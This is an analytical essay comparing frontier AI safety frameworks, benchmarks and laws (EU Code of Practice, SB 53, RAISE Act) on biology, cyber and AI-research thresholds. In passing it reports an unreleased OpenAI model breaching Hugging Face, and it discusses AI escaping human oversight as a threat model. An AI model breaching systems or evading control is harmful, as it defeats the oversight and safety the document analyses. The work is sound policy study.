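# Does Passing One AI Safety Framework's Checks Predict Passing Another's?

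## What passing a safety framework means, and what it would be to predict it

A frontier AI safety framework is a published set of rules by which a company or a government decides whether the risks of an AI model are acceptable. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write their own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

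Safety frameworks cover many of the same dangers: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that acts or does AI research with little human control. Governments and independent researchers check many of the same models for much the same things. A buyer or regulator who learns that a model has passed one set of checks may well assume that it would pass another. Testing that assumption requires first deciding what counts as a pass and what counts as predicting one.

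### From a danger to a decision

Developers work backwards from a danger, a method they call threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the leading developers' own association, describes the steps. Analysts pick a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, then work out who might attempt it and what a model would have to be able to do to make the attempt succeed. That ability becomes the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protections.

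Next the developer tests the model. If the results fall below the threshold, the developer can release the model with ordinary protections. If they reach it, the developer must add safeguards to limit the harm the model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, or restricting who gets access. The developer then reassesses whether the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards. Because the requirements depend on the test results, people in the field call them "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes the same order of events, in which developers test the model's capabilities before adding safeguards and then analyse the remaining risk, often by having testers attack the protected model.

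People make the final decision, usually without a numerical threshold that determines it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process of early-warning tests, then a wider analysis of the model's capabilities, and finally an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that frameworks seldom quantify acceptable risk, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power.

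Some verdicts are neither a clear yes nor a clear no. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). In 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the top level of its framework, for cyberattacks. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High".

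Frameworks also change over time, so a pass from 2024 and a pass from late 2026 are under different rules, even at the same company. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a governance research centre, describes the February 2026 version as a substantial rewrite. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which is organised around Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers.

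Safety checks come from laws and government testing as well as company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union has a Code of Practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now keeps a separate document explaining how it meets such requirements. Government programmes, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, test models directly, but most countries have limited capacity to do this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and rated most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions.

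Public benchmark suites are collections of benchmarks, each with a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. A suite is not strictly a framework, because nobody has to act on its scores. But suites are the richest source of data on whether one safety result correlates with another, because a suite can test dozens of companies' models on the same questions, while a company judges only its own models.

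### Three kinds of pass

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, tests it on biology and finds that it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Heron has crossed the capability threshold, so it does not pass if passing means staying below that threshold.

The developer then trains Heron to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and hires outside attackers, who get nothing useful from it in several weeks. The company's reviewers judge the safeguards adequate, and in that sense Heron passes. Under a similar rule, OpenAI can release a model that reaches its High threshold, but only after it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

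Now a university group gives Heron a behaviour test, which measures what a model tends to do, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. The group chooses HarmBench, a public set of 400 requests that a model should refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 of them ask for copyright-protected text. Heron's developer never trained it to refuse those requests. Heron refuses the other 300, complies with the 100, and scores 75%. If the group's pass mark is 90%, Heron fails.

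These results are all correct and consistent with one another. The capability result concerns what Heron could help a malicious user do, the safeguard result concerns how hard it is to get at that ability, and the behaviour score concerns a mix of requests, many of them unrelated to weapons. A weaker model could show the opposite pattern. It could lack the biology capability to come near the threshold, have no special safeguards to assess, and comply with every request in HarmBench.

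Under many frameworks, reviewers assess special safeguards only for models that have reached a capability threshold, or that might have. Passing a safeguards check under one framework is therefore some reason to expect that the model would *fail* to stay below a similar threshold under another. Combining the different senses of "pass" in a single count would mix positive and negative relationships.

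### Tests, suites and verdicts

Results might also carry over at one level but not at another. The lowest level is a single test, such as a set of virology questions. The next is a suite of tests. HELM Safety, a public suite from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one score. Stewart and colleagues point out that two models with the same overall score may differ sharply on a particular behaviour. For example, a model that scores 0.90 on all five benchmarks has the same average as one that scores 1.00 on four and 0.50 on the fifth.

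The top level is the verdict, the framework's overall decision about a model. It depends on test results, evidence about safeguards, expert opinion and a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Two companies could get the same score on the same virology test and still reach opposite verdicts, because one sets a lower threshold or trusts its filters more. They could also reach the same verdict using entirely different tests. Inferring verdicts from test results therefore needs its own argument, though it is tempting because data are plentiful for individual tests but scarce for verdicts.

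### What prediction requires

For a given sense of "pass" and a given level, passing check A predicts passing check B only if the chance of passing B among models that have passed A differs from B's overall pass rate, or P(B | A) ≠ P(B). If the two are equal, knowing a model's result on A does not help predict its result on B.

A high rate of agreement is no substitute. Imagine 100 models, of which 95 pass A and 95 pass B, with no relation at all between the two checks. On average they will divide like this:

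| | Pass B | Fail B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 90.25 | 4.75 | 95 |
| Fail A | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

A and B agree on about 90.5% of models, since 90.25 pass both and 0.25 fail both. But of the 95 models that pass A, 90.25 also pass B, which is 95%, the same rate as for all models, so passing A does not help predict passing B. The agreement is high only because nearly all models pass each framework.

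At these rates, a pass would not be very informative even if the two checks were perfectly related. If the same five models failed both checks, agreement would be 100%, but a pass on A would raise the chance of passing B by only five points, from 95% to 100%. A failure on A would be far more informative, because it would raise the chance of failing B from 5% to 100%. Most of the evidence on whether two checks are related therefore comes from models that fail at least one of them, and in a field with high pass rates there are few such models. If only half of all models passed each check, a pass on A could in principle move the chance of passing B to anything between 0 and 100%.

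Stewart and colleagues found such lopsided results on three of the datasets in HELM Safety, where average pass rates were between 92% and 94% and almost every model passed almost every item. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%.

### Rankings and cut-offs

Many benchmarks have no official pass mark, so researchers tend to compare how they rank models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. A value of +1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

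Five invented models show how it works.

| Model | Score on A | Rank on A | Score on B | Rank on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| Q | 94 | 2 | 66 | 1 |
| R | 90 | 3 | 55 | 3 |
| S | 85 | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| T | 70 | 5 | 48 | 4 |

Squaring the difference between each model's two ranks gives 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. When no scores are tied, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n³ − n), where n is the number of models. With five models that gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

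A correlation of 0.8 is high by the field's standards. Desai and colleagues describe an average of 0.74 between their own rankings and HELM's as strong agreement. But it is weak evidence, because with only five models, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen.

If the pass mark is 80 for A and 64 for B, four of the five models pass A and only Q passes B. Although the two checks have a strong rank correlation of 0.8, they give the same result for only two models, Q and T. Of the four models that pass A, 25% pass B, compared with 20% of all five, a gain of only five percentage points.

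Two checks that rank systems identically can still give different results if their cut-offs differ. Any system that passes the stricter check will then pass the more lenient one, but a system that passes the lenient check may still fail the stricter one. Passing the stricter check is therefore the better predictor, which a correlation coefficient cannot show because it is the same in both directions.

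### What the tests measure

A correlation between two tests, however large, does not explain why they agree. Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly. They call the property a test is meant to measure a *construct*. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives mathematical reasoning as an example. Researchers cannot measure it directly in a model, as they could a person's height, so they infer it from scores on sets of problems.

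Constructs in AI safety are often vaguer than that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most defined what they were supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of something contested, and the paper gives "harmlessness" as an example. If two tests of harmlessness disagree, one of them may be bad, or their makers may mean different things by the word.

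Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs both convergent validity, which is evidence that tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that tests of different constructs agree less strongly. In Kearns's example, a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, and scores on the two should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, they may all be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and there are no grounds for saying that any of them measures mathematical ability in particular.

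Tests often fail the second requirement. Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit", in which part of the score comes from the trait and part from the method of measuring it. They reprinted data from 1934 in which researchers had measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, so the method affected the scores far more than the trait did.

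In AI testing, the method includes the format of the questions and the scorer, meaning the rule, human or AI model that turns an answer into a score, along with its instructions and cut-off. Two frameworks that share a scorer might agree for that reason alone. Campbell and Fiske used "validity" for agreement between methods as different as possible, and "reliability" for agreement between near-identical methods. By their standard, two companies that run the same biology test and get the same result have learned that the test is repeatable, but not whether it measures danger.

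Research on benchmarks often uses latent factors, which are unobserved traits that researchers infer from the pattern of scores on many tests. The simplest model treats each score as the trait multiplied by a weight, plus error. The weight, or loading, expresses how much the test depends on the trait. If there is a single factor, scores are on a standard scale and errors are unrelated, the ordinary correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 correlate at 0.81, but if one loading is 0.9 and the other is 0.3, the correlation is only 0.27. Two tests can therefore correlate weakly even though both depend on the same trait.

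Psychologists developed these methods for people, and Kearns gives reasons to be careful when applying them to AI models. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, so the released models may not be a representative sample. New models also replace old ones quickly, which makes a factor found one year hard to reproduce the next. A model's size, which has no real counterpart in people, strongly affects its performance on most tasks, so a factor that looks like a distinct ability may mostly reflect size.

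## How far the companies' danger thresholds match

Comparing the wording of two frameworks can sometimes show, without any test results, whether a model that passes one framework's check would also pass the other's. If every model that crosses company B's capability threshold must also cross company A's, then a model that stays below A's threshold also stays below B's. As with benchmark cut-offs, the inference runs only from the stricter check to the more lenient one. Here A's check is stricter because its threshold is easier to reach. The inference also applies only when passing means staying below a capability threshold.

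In December 2025, METR found danger thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. The nine frameworks with thresholds don't all cover the same dangers. Meta has thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons but none for automated AI research. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. Testing differs too. Only seven of the twelve companies said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities, and a company that tries less hard can report a lower capability for the same model.

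The comparison also depends on which versions of the frameworks are in force. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. OpenAI's latest published version is version 2, from April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its top thresholds. (The title refers to an unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.) But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still applies version 2's definition of "Critical" to a new model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists the main changes as a stricter security standard and lower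 "Tracked Capability Levels", which call for assessment and protections before a model reaches a full threshold. Neither change rewords the existing thresholds. Google DeepMind has added the tracked levels only in certain domains, where "below the threshold" can now mean below either the tracked level or the full threshold.

### Biology

The companies' biology thresholds are very similar. Each describes a weapon, a person with limited means, and how much help that person gets. Here are four of them, including Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its framework.

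| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Create known chemical or biological threats | Tools available in 2021 |
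| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out reference scenarios, adding severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High (known weapons) | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a STEM education | Develop and deliver a known weapon | Not stated |

The labels are less consistent than the definitions. OpenAI's "novice" and Microsoft's "medium-skilled" actor are roughly the same person.

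If Anthropic's "significantly help" and OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" mean the same amount of help, a model that stays below OpenAI's High threshold should normally stay below Anthropic's too. This is because a model crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it can help someone with a science degree both make and deploy a catastrophic weapon, whereas High requires only help with creating a known threat. A model that can help someone produce a known toxin but not spread it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

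A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold would probably cross OpenAI's too, but this isn't certain. Anthropic counts help with *obtaining* a weapon, so a model that helped a thief steal a pathogen from a laboratory could cross its threshold without helping anyone create anything. OpenAI asks whether the help "enables" people to create the threat, which arguably requires more than helping them significantly.

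Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to place in this order because it also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy covered those until version 2.2, but the thresholds in version 3.4 mention only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, with no threshold. A model that was useless for biology but good at designing a radiological device could therefore pass at Anthropic and OpenAI and fail at Google DeepMind.

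Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher biology threshold, concerned mostly with new weapons. Anthropic's applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or run the whole process of making a "regulated or novel" biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. A model that could run a laboratory unaided and produce a long-known, regulated pathogen would therefore be Critical for OpenAI without necessarily crossing Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic last revised its threshold in May 2026. In version 2.2, a year earlier, the corresponding threshold concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately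 resourced states.

Microsoft's scale differs in kind because its lowest level, as METR quotes it, includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering such weapons. On that wording, a highly capable model could count as low-risk because it refuses. OpenAI tries to rule this out by running its capability tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, so a pass at Microsoft that rested on refusals would predict nothing about the result of OpenAI's test. xAI's framework differs by relying heavily on numerical benchmark scores, and nobody can tell by reading the frameworks whether a given score amounts to "meaningful" assistance.

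Words of degree also make the other companies' thresholds hard to compare. None of the thresholds in the table defines how much help is significant or meaningful, so reviewers at each company have to decide, and two companies with identically worded biology thresholds could decide differently. OpenAI sets score levels in advance that indicate a threshold may have been reached, but its reviewers then make a judgment based on all the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been reached.

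### Cyberattack

The companies' written thresholds clearly differ for cyberattack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording at the three companies and found that Anthropic had no threshold. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic named the danger but said that the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.4, although it still tests for cyber abilities. Because there is no threshold to cross, every model "passes" by default, so a pass has no value in predicting whether a model will pass another company's check.

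OpenAI has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the defenders in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

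Google DeepMind's version 3.0 has a single level, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues judge that this describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High, and that neither of the other two companies has an equivalent of Critical. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm expected to result, so a model can reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level.

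A model that can break into ordinary company networks by itself would reach OpenAI's High threshold, but it might not reach Google DeepMind's. If criminal gangs already have more ways into networks than they can use, and are limited by the difficulty of collecting ransoms without being caught, extra break-ins might add little harm. The model would then stay below Google DeepMind's threshold until the gangs solved the ransom problem.

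A model that passes at OpenAI would probably also pass at Google DeepMind in most cases, but there are exceptions. For example, a model that made phishing emails slightly more convincing might add severe harm in total if enough criminals used it, even without automating an attack from start to finish. OpenAI could still rate this model High, because it defines removing bottlenecks as *including* automation, which leaves room for other ways of removing them. OpenAI's reviewers would have to decide, because the text does not settle the question.

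### Automated AI research

The companies set these thresholds because they fear AI will speed up its own development faster than people can oversee it. Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress is running at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Double the rate means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a year normally brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

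OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach. A model meets it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, at which a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 would take about four weeks.

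A model that meets Anthropic's threshold, by replacing an entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress, would surely help at least as much as giving every researcher a good assistant, which is OpenAI's threshold for High. So a model that stays below High also stays below Anthropic's threshold. This inference is the closest to a strict entailment in any of the three dangers, but it is useful only for models below High.

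A model can stay below Anthropic's threshold but reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, or the reverse. A model that tripled the pace of progress compared with 2024 would shorten the step that took about twenty weeks then to just under seven. If 2024 is a fair baseline for Anthropic's threshold, this model would cross it but, on speed alone, stay below Critical. A superhuman research agent that cost a hundred times as much to run as the people it could replace would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. But it wouldn't meet Anthropic's cost condition, and it might be too expensive to double the pace of progress.

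Anthropic has had to keep adjusting its definition. Its earlier wording left unclear whether AI had to double progress itself or only researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant progress. In July it addressed a harder case, deciding that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The same case could easily count as High at OpenAI, where the test is the model's effect on researchers. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

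### Putting the thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to make such thresholds comparable. They want a common minimum that would apply to every company, along with a shared way of measuring it, and companies could still set stricter limits of their own. For cyberattack and biology the common unit is expected harm per year. An analyst divides the danger into types of attack and, for each type, multiplies three numbers:

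expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The analyst does this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it. The difference, summed over all types of attack, is the harm the model adds. A final multiplier adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public and less than 1 if only vetted customers get access. It can be more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its protections.

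Here is an invented example with one type of attack, ransomware against medium-sized firms. To succeed, criminals must break in, spread through the network and then extract a payment. Without the model, their chances at those steps are 40%, 25% and 20%, which multiply to give a 2% chance of success. With 10,000 attempts a year and $1 million of harm per success, the expected harm is $200 million a year.

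The model raises the chance of breaking in to 50% and the chance of spreading to 40%, while payment remains at 20%. The overall chance of success doubles to 4%. Attacks are also easier to launch, so the number of attempts rises to 15,000. Expected harm is now $600 million, and the model has added $400 million. If the common limit were $300 million, the result would depend on the release:

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Result |
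|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 | $40 million | Below the limit |
| Public service | 1 | $400 million | Above the limit |
| Free to download | 1.5 | $600 million | Above the limit |

A threshold based only on capability would give the same result in all three rows, because the model is the same. The scale can therefore convert OpenAI's kind of threshold into Google DeepMind's. But the multiplier accounts for access controls, which are safeguards, so a model that passes by scoring below the limit may be weak, or it may be dangerous but well guarded, and the single number doesn't show which.

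Anterola and colleagues start from a rough estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They say that their figures for the division of harm among types of attack, the chances of success and the release multipliers are their own illustrative estimates. On their central figures, a company with a model able to carry out a full network intrusion would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep added harm under $1 billion a year, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. If the true starting figure were $100 billion or $1 trillion, the $67 billion would become about $13 billion or $134 billion.

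Those figures are all above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access holds despite the uncertainty in the starting figure. The conclusion about vetted access is much less secure because it depends heavily on a multiplier that nobody has measured. Measuring harm in a common unit also doesn't settle where to put the limit. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion from a California law, where it applies to a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that added $67 billion a year would be far above the $1 billion limit but below OpenAI's damage threshold.

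Perhaps for this reason, the minimum they propose for cyberattack is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest threshold once it can complete all 32 steps, which no model had done before 2026. Before testing, the tester must fix the number of trials, the software around the model and the amount of computation. Computation matters because models get further through the simulation when they have more of it, with no sign yet of levelling off.

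This test is usable because an outsider can run it, but it has a statistical weakness. Anterola and colleagues do not want a single lucky run to decide the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there is even one success, so a single lucky run still decides the result.

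The number of trials then matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of ten trials about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Two testers who each ran ten trials would therefore reach opposite results by chance about 48% of the time. With sixty trials each, they would disagree only about 9% of the time. When a model is close to the threshold, passing one company's check doesn't guarantee passing another's, even if both use the same test and threshold.

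For AI research, Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm, because faster research could worsen many dangers and has no single route to damage. They propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. They consider this workable now and say it covers the wording of all three companies. The check fits the conditions about speed best, because a model might become able to replace a research staff some time before anyone could see the effect in the trend.

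The same formula could not produce a number for biology because the evidence to put into it is too thin, so the exercise was used to identify what is missing. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can count incidents and estimate losses, and they can safely rehearse whole attacks on simulated networks. Biological attacks are very rare, and nobody can ethically rehearse one from start to finish. If experts' estimates of the number of attempts differed by a factor of 100, and their estimates of the chance of success by another factor of 100, the resulting estimates of harm could differ by a factor of 10,000. Almost any model could then fall on either side of a limit. The companies' thresholds are most similar in wording for biology, where it is hardest to check whether they agree in substance.

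### Thresholds that depend on competitors

A model's result can also change because of something another company does. Heron, the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, fails in May because its developer's reviewers decide that its filter is too weak. In June a competitor releases an equally capable model with no filter, free for anyone to download. The reviewers now ask how much danger Heron would *add* when the other model is already available. They decide that it would add very little and release Heron with the same filter they rejected in May.

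OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic may use marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. It must then publish an analysis of how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

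In both frameworks, the competitor's release affects whether safeguards are adequate, but not whether the model has crossed a capability threshold such as OpenAI's High threshold for biology. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, which a new release can't change. Meta's thresholds may work differently because, according to METR, they depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model can hardly do that if a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe.

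Competitors can also make the rules stricter. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model above the AI research threshold, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will delay its own development until its protections are at least as strong. A model acceptable in May could then become unacceptable in June because other companies had become safer.

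Anthropic justifies these clauses by saying that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If the careful ones stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI gives the narrower reason that once an unprotected model is available elsewhere, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk.

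The objection is that a model does not become less dangerous because another dangerous model exists. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point, and each of five later models adds a fifth of a point. Each of the five looks minor beside the first, but together they double the added risk. Anterola and colleagues also warn that when one company adopts weaker conditions, others come under pressure to do the same. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer, which is meant to prevent such a race, but the weakest company's standard still determines how far OpenAI's may fall. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own share is small, which makes its reasoning visible but does not limit the total risk.

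These clauses make companies' verdicts agree more often for reasons that have little to do with the models. If two companies relax their safeguards after the same release by a third, each will begin to pass models it would have failed a month earlier. Their verdicts will match more often, though neither company has learned anything new about what its models can do or how well its filters work. Such a pass also goes out of date if the competitor withdraws its model or adds protections, even if the model that passed hasn't changed.

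## How far laws, codes and outside scorecards match

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily. Governments have since attached legal duties to them, so a developer can now satisfy its own reviewers but not a regulator. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found only a few government frameworks for general-purpose AI, which focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. Three of the main ones are the European Union's Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

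### What each regime requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission offers the Code, which is voluntary to sign, as a way for developers of the most advanced models to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

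A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must assess four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each danger, it tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with criteria it set beforehand. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasoning and test results to the EU's AI Office.

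The Code requires testers to work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must have enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests, and where appropriate they must test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe.

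The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, has no such rules on method. It covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with one of the same four kinds of weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they approach ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers.

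The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, often word for word. The governor signed an earlier version in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has to comply with it yet. Some details differ. For example, developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York but within 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules, which could make the two laws diverge again.

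| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Tests | State of the art, with rules on method | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | Developer explains its approach | Developer explains its approach in detail |
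| Who sets the risk limit | Developer, in advance | Developer | Developer |
| Who enforces it | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
| Main ways to fail | Releasing a model despite unacceptable risk; neglecting the required procedures | Breaking one's own framework; misleading the public; failing to publish or report | Same as California |
| Largest penalty for breaking one's own framework | Not in the Code | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

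The regimes also differ in what they cover. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through a $2 billion attack on a chain of hospitals. The state laws cover cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so they would not cover this one. The EU's Code would, because its cyber category includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious people. The Code also covers manipulation, which neither state law does, and requires developers to set measurable tiers of manipulative capability. A framework with no threshold for manipulation can therefore satisfy California's law and still fall short of the Code.

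Both state laws apply only to models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. If training Heron, the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, took 9 × 10^25 operations, neither law would apply to it. Heron would "pass" only because it was never checked, as would a model at a company with no threshold.

Competitors' releases also affect results differently under the state laws and the Code. The state laws disregard the risk from publicly available information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. Heron therefore can't discount a risk because a rival's unprotected model provides the same information. The Code has no such exclusion, but it exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is free to download, so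 a competitor's release can turn a failure on that commitment into a pass.

### Following one's own rules

The state laws mainly require a company to follow its own framework. For example, two developers, Alder and Birch, might own identical copies of Heron, both over the computing limit. Alder's framework sets its biology threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, while Birch's sets it at helping experts design a new one. Heron crosses the first threshold but not the second. Both developers therefore follow their frameworks when Alder adds a filter and vets its customers and Birch releases Heron with neither safeguard.

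If Alder promised six rounds of attacks on its filter and ran only five, it would have broken the law. Birch would not have, even though its version is far easier to misuse. A company that promises more has more ways to break the law, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague.

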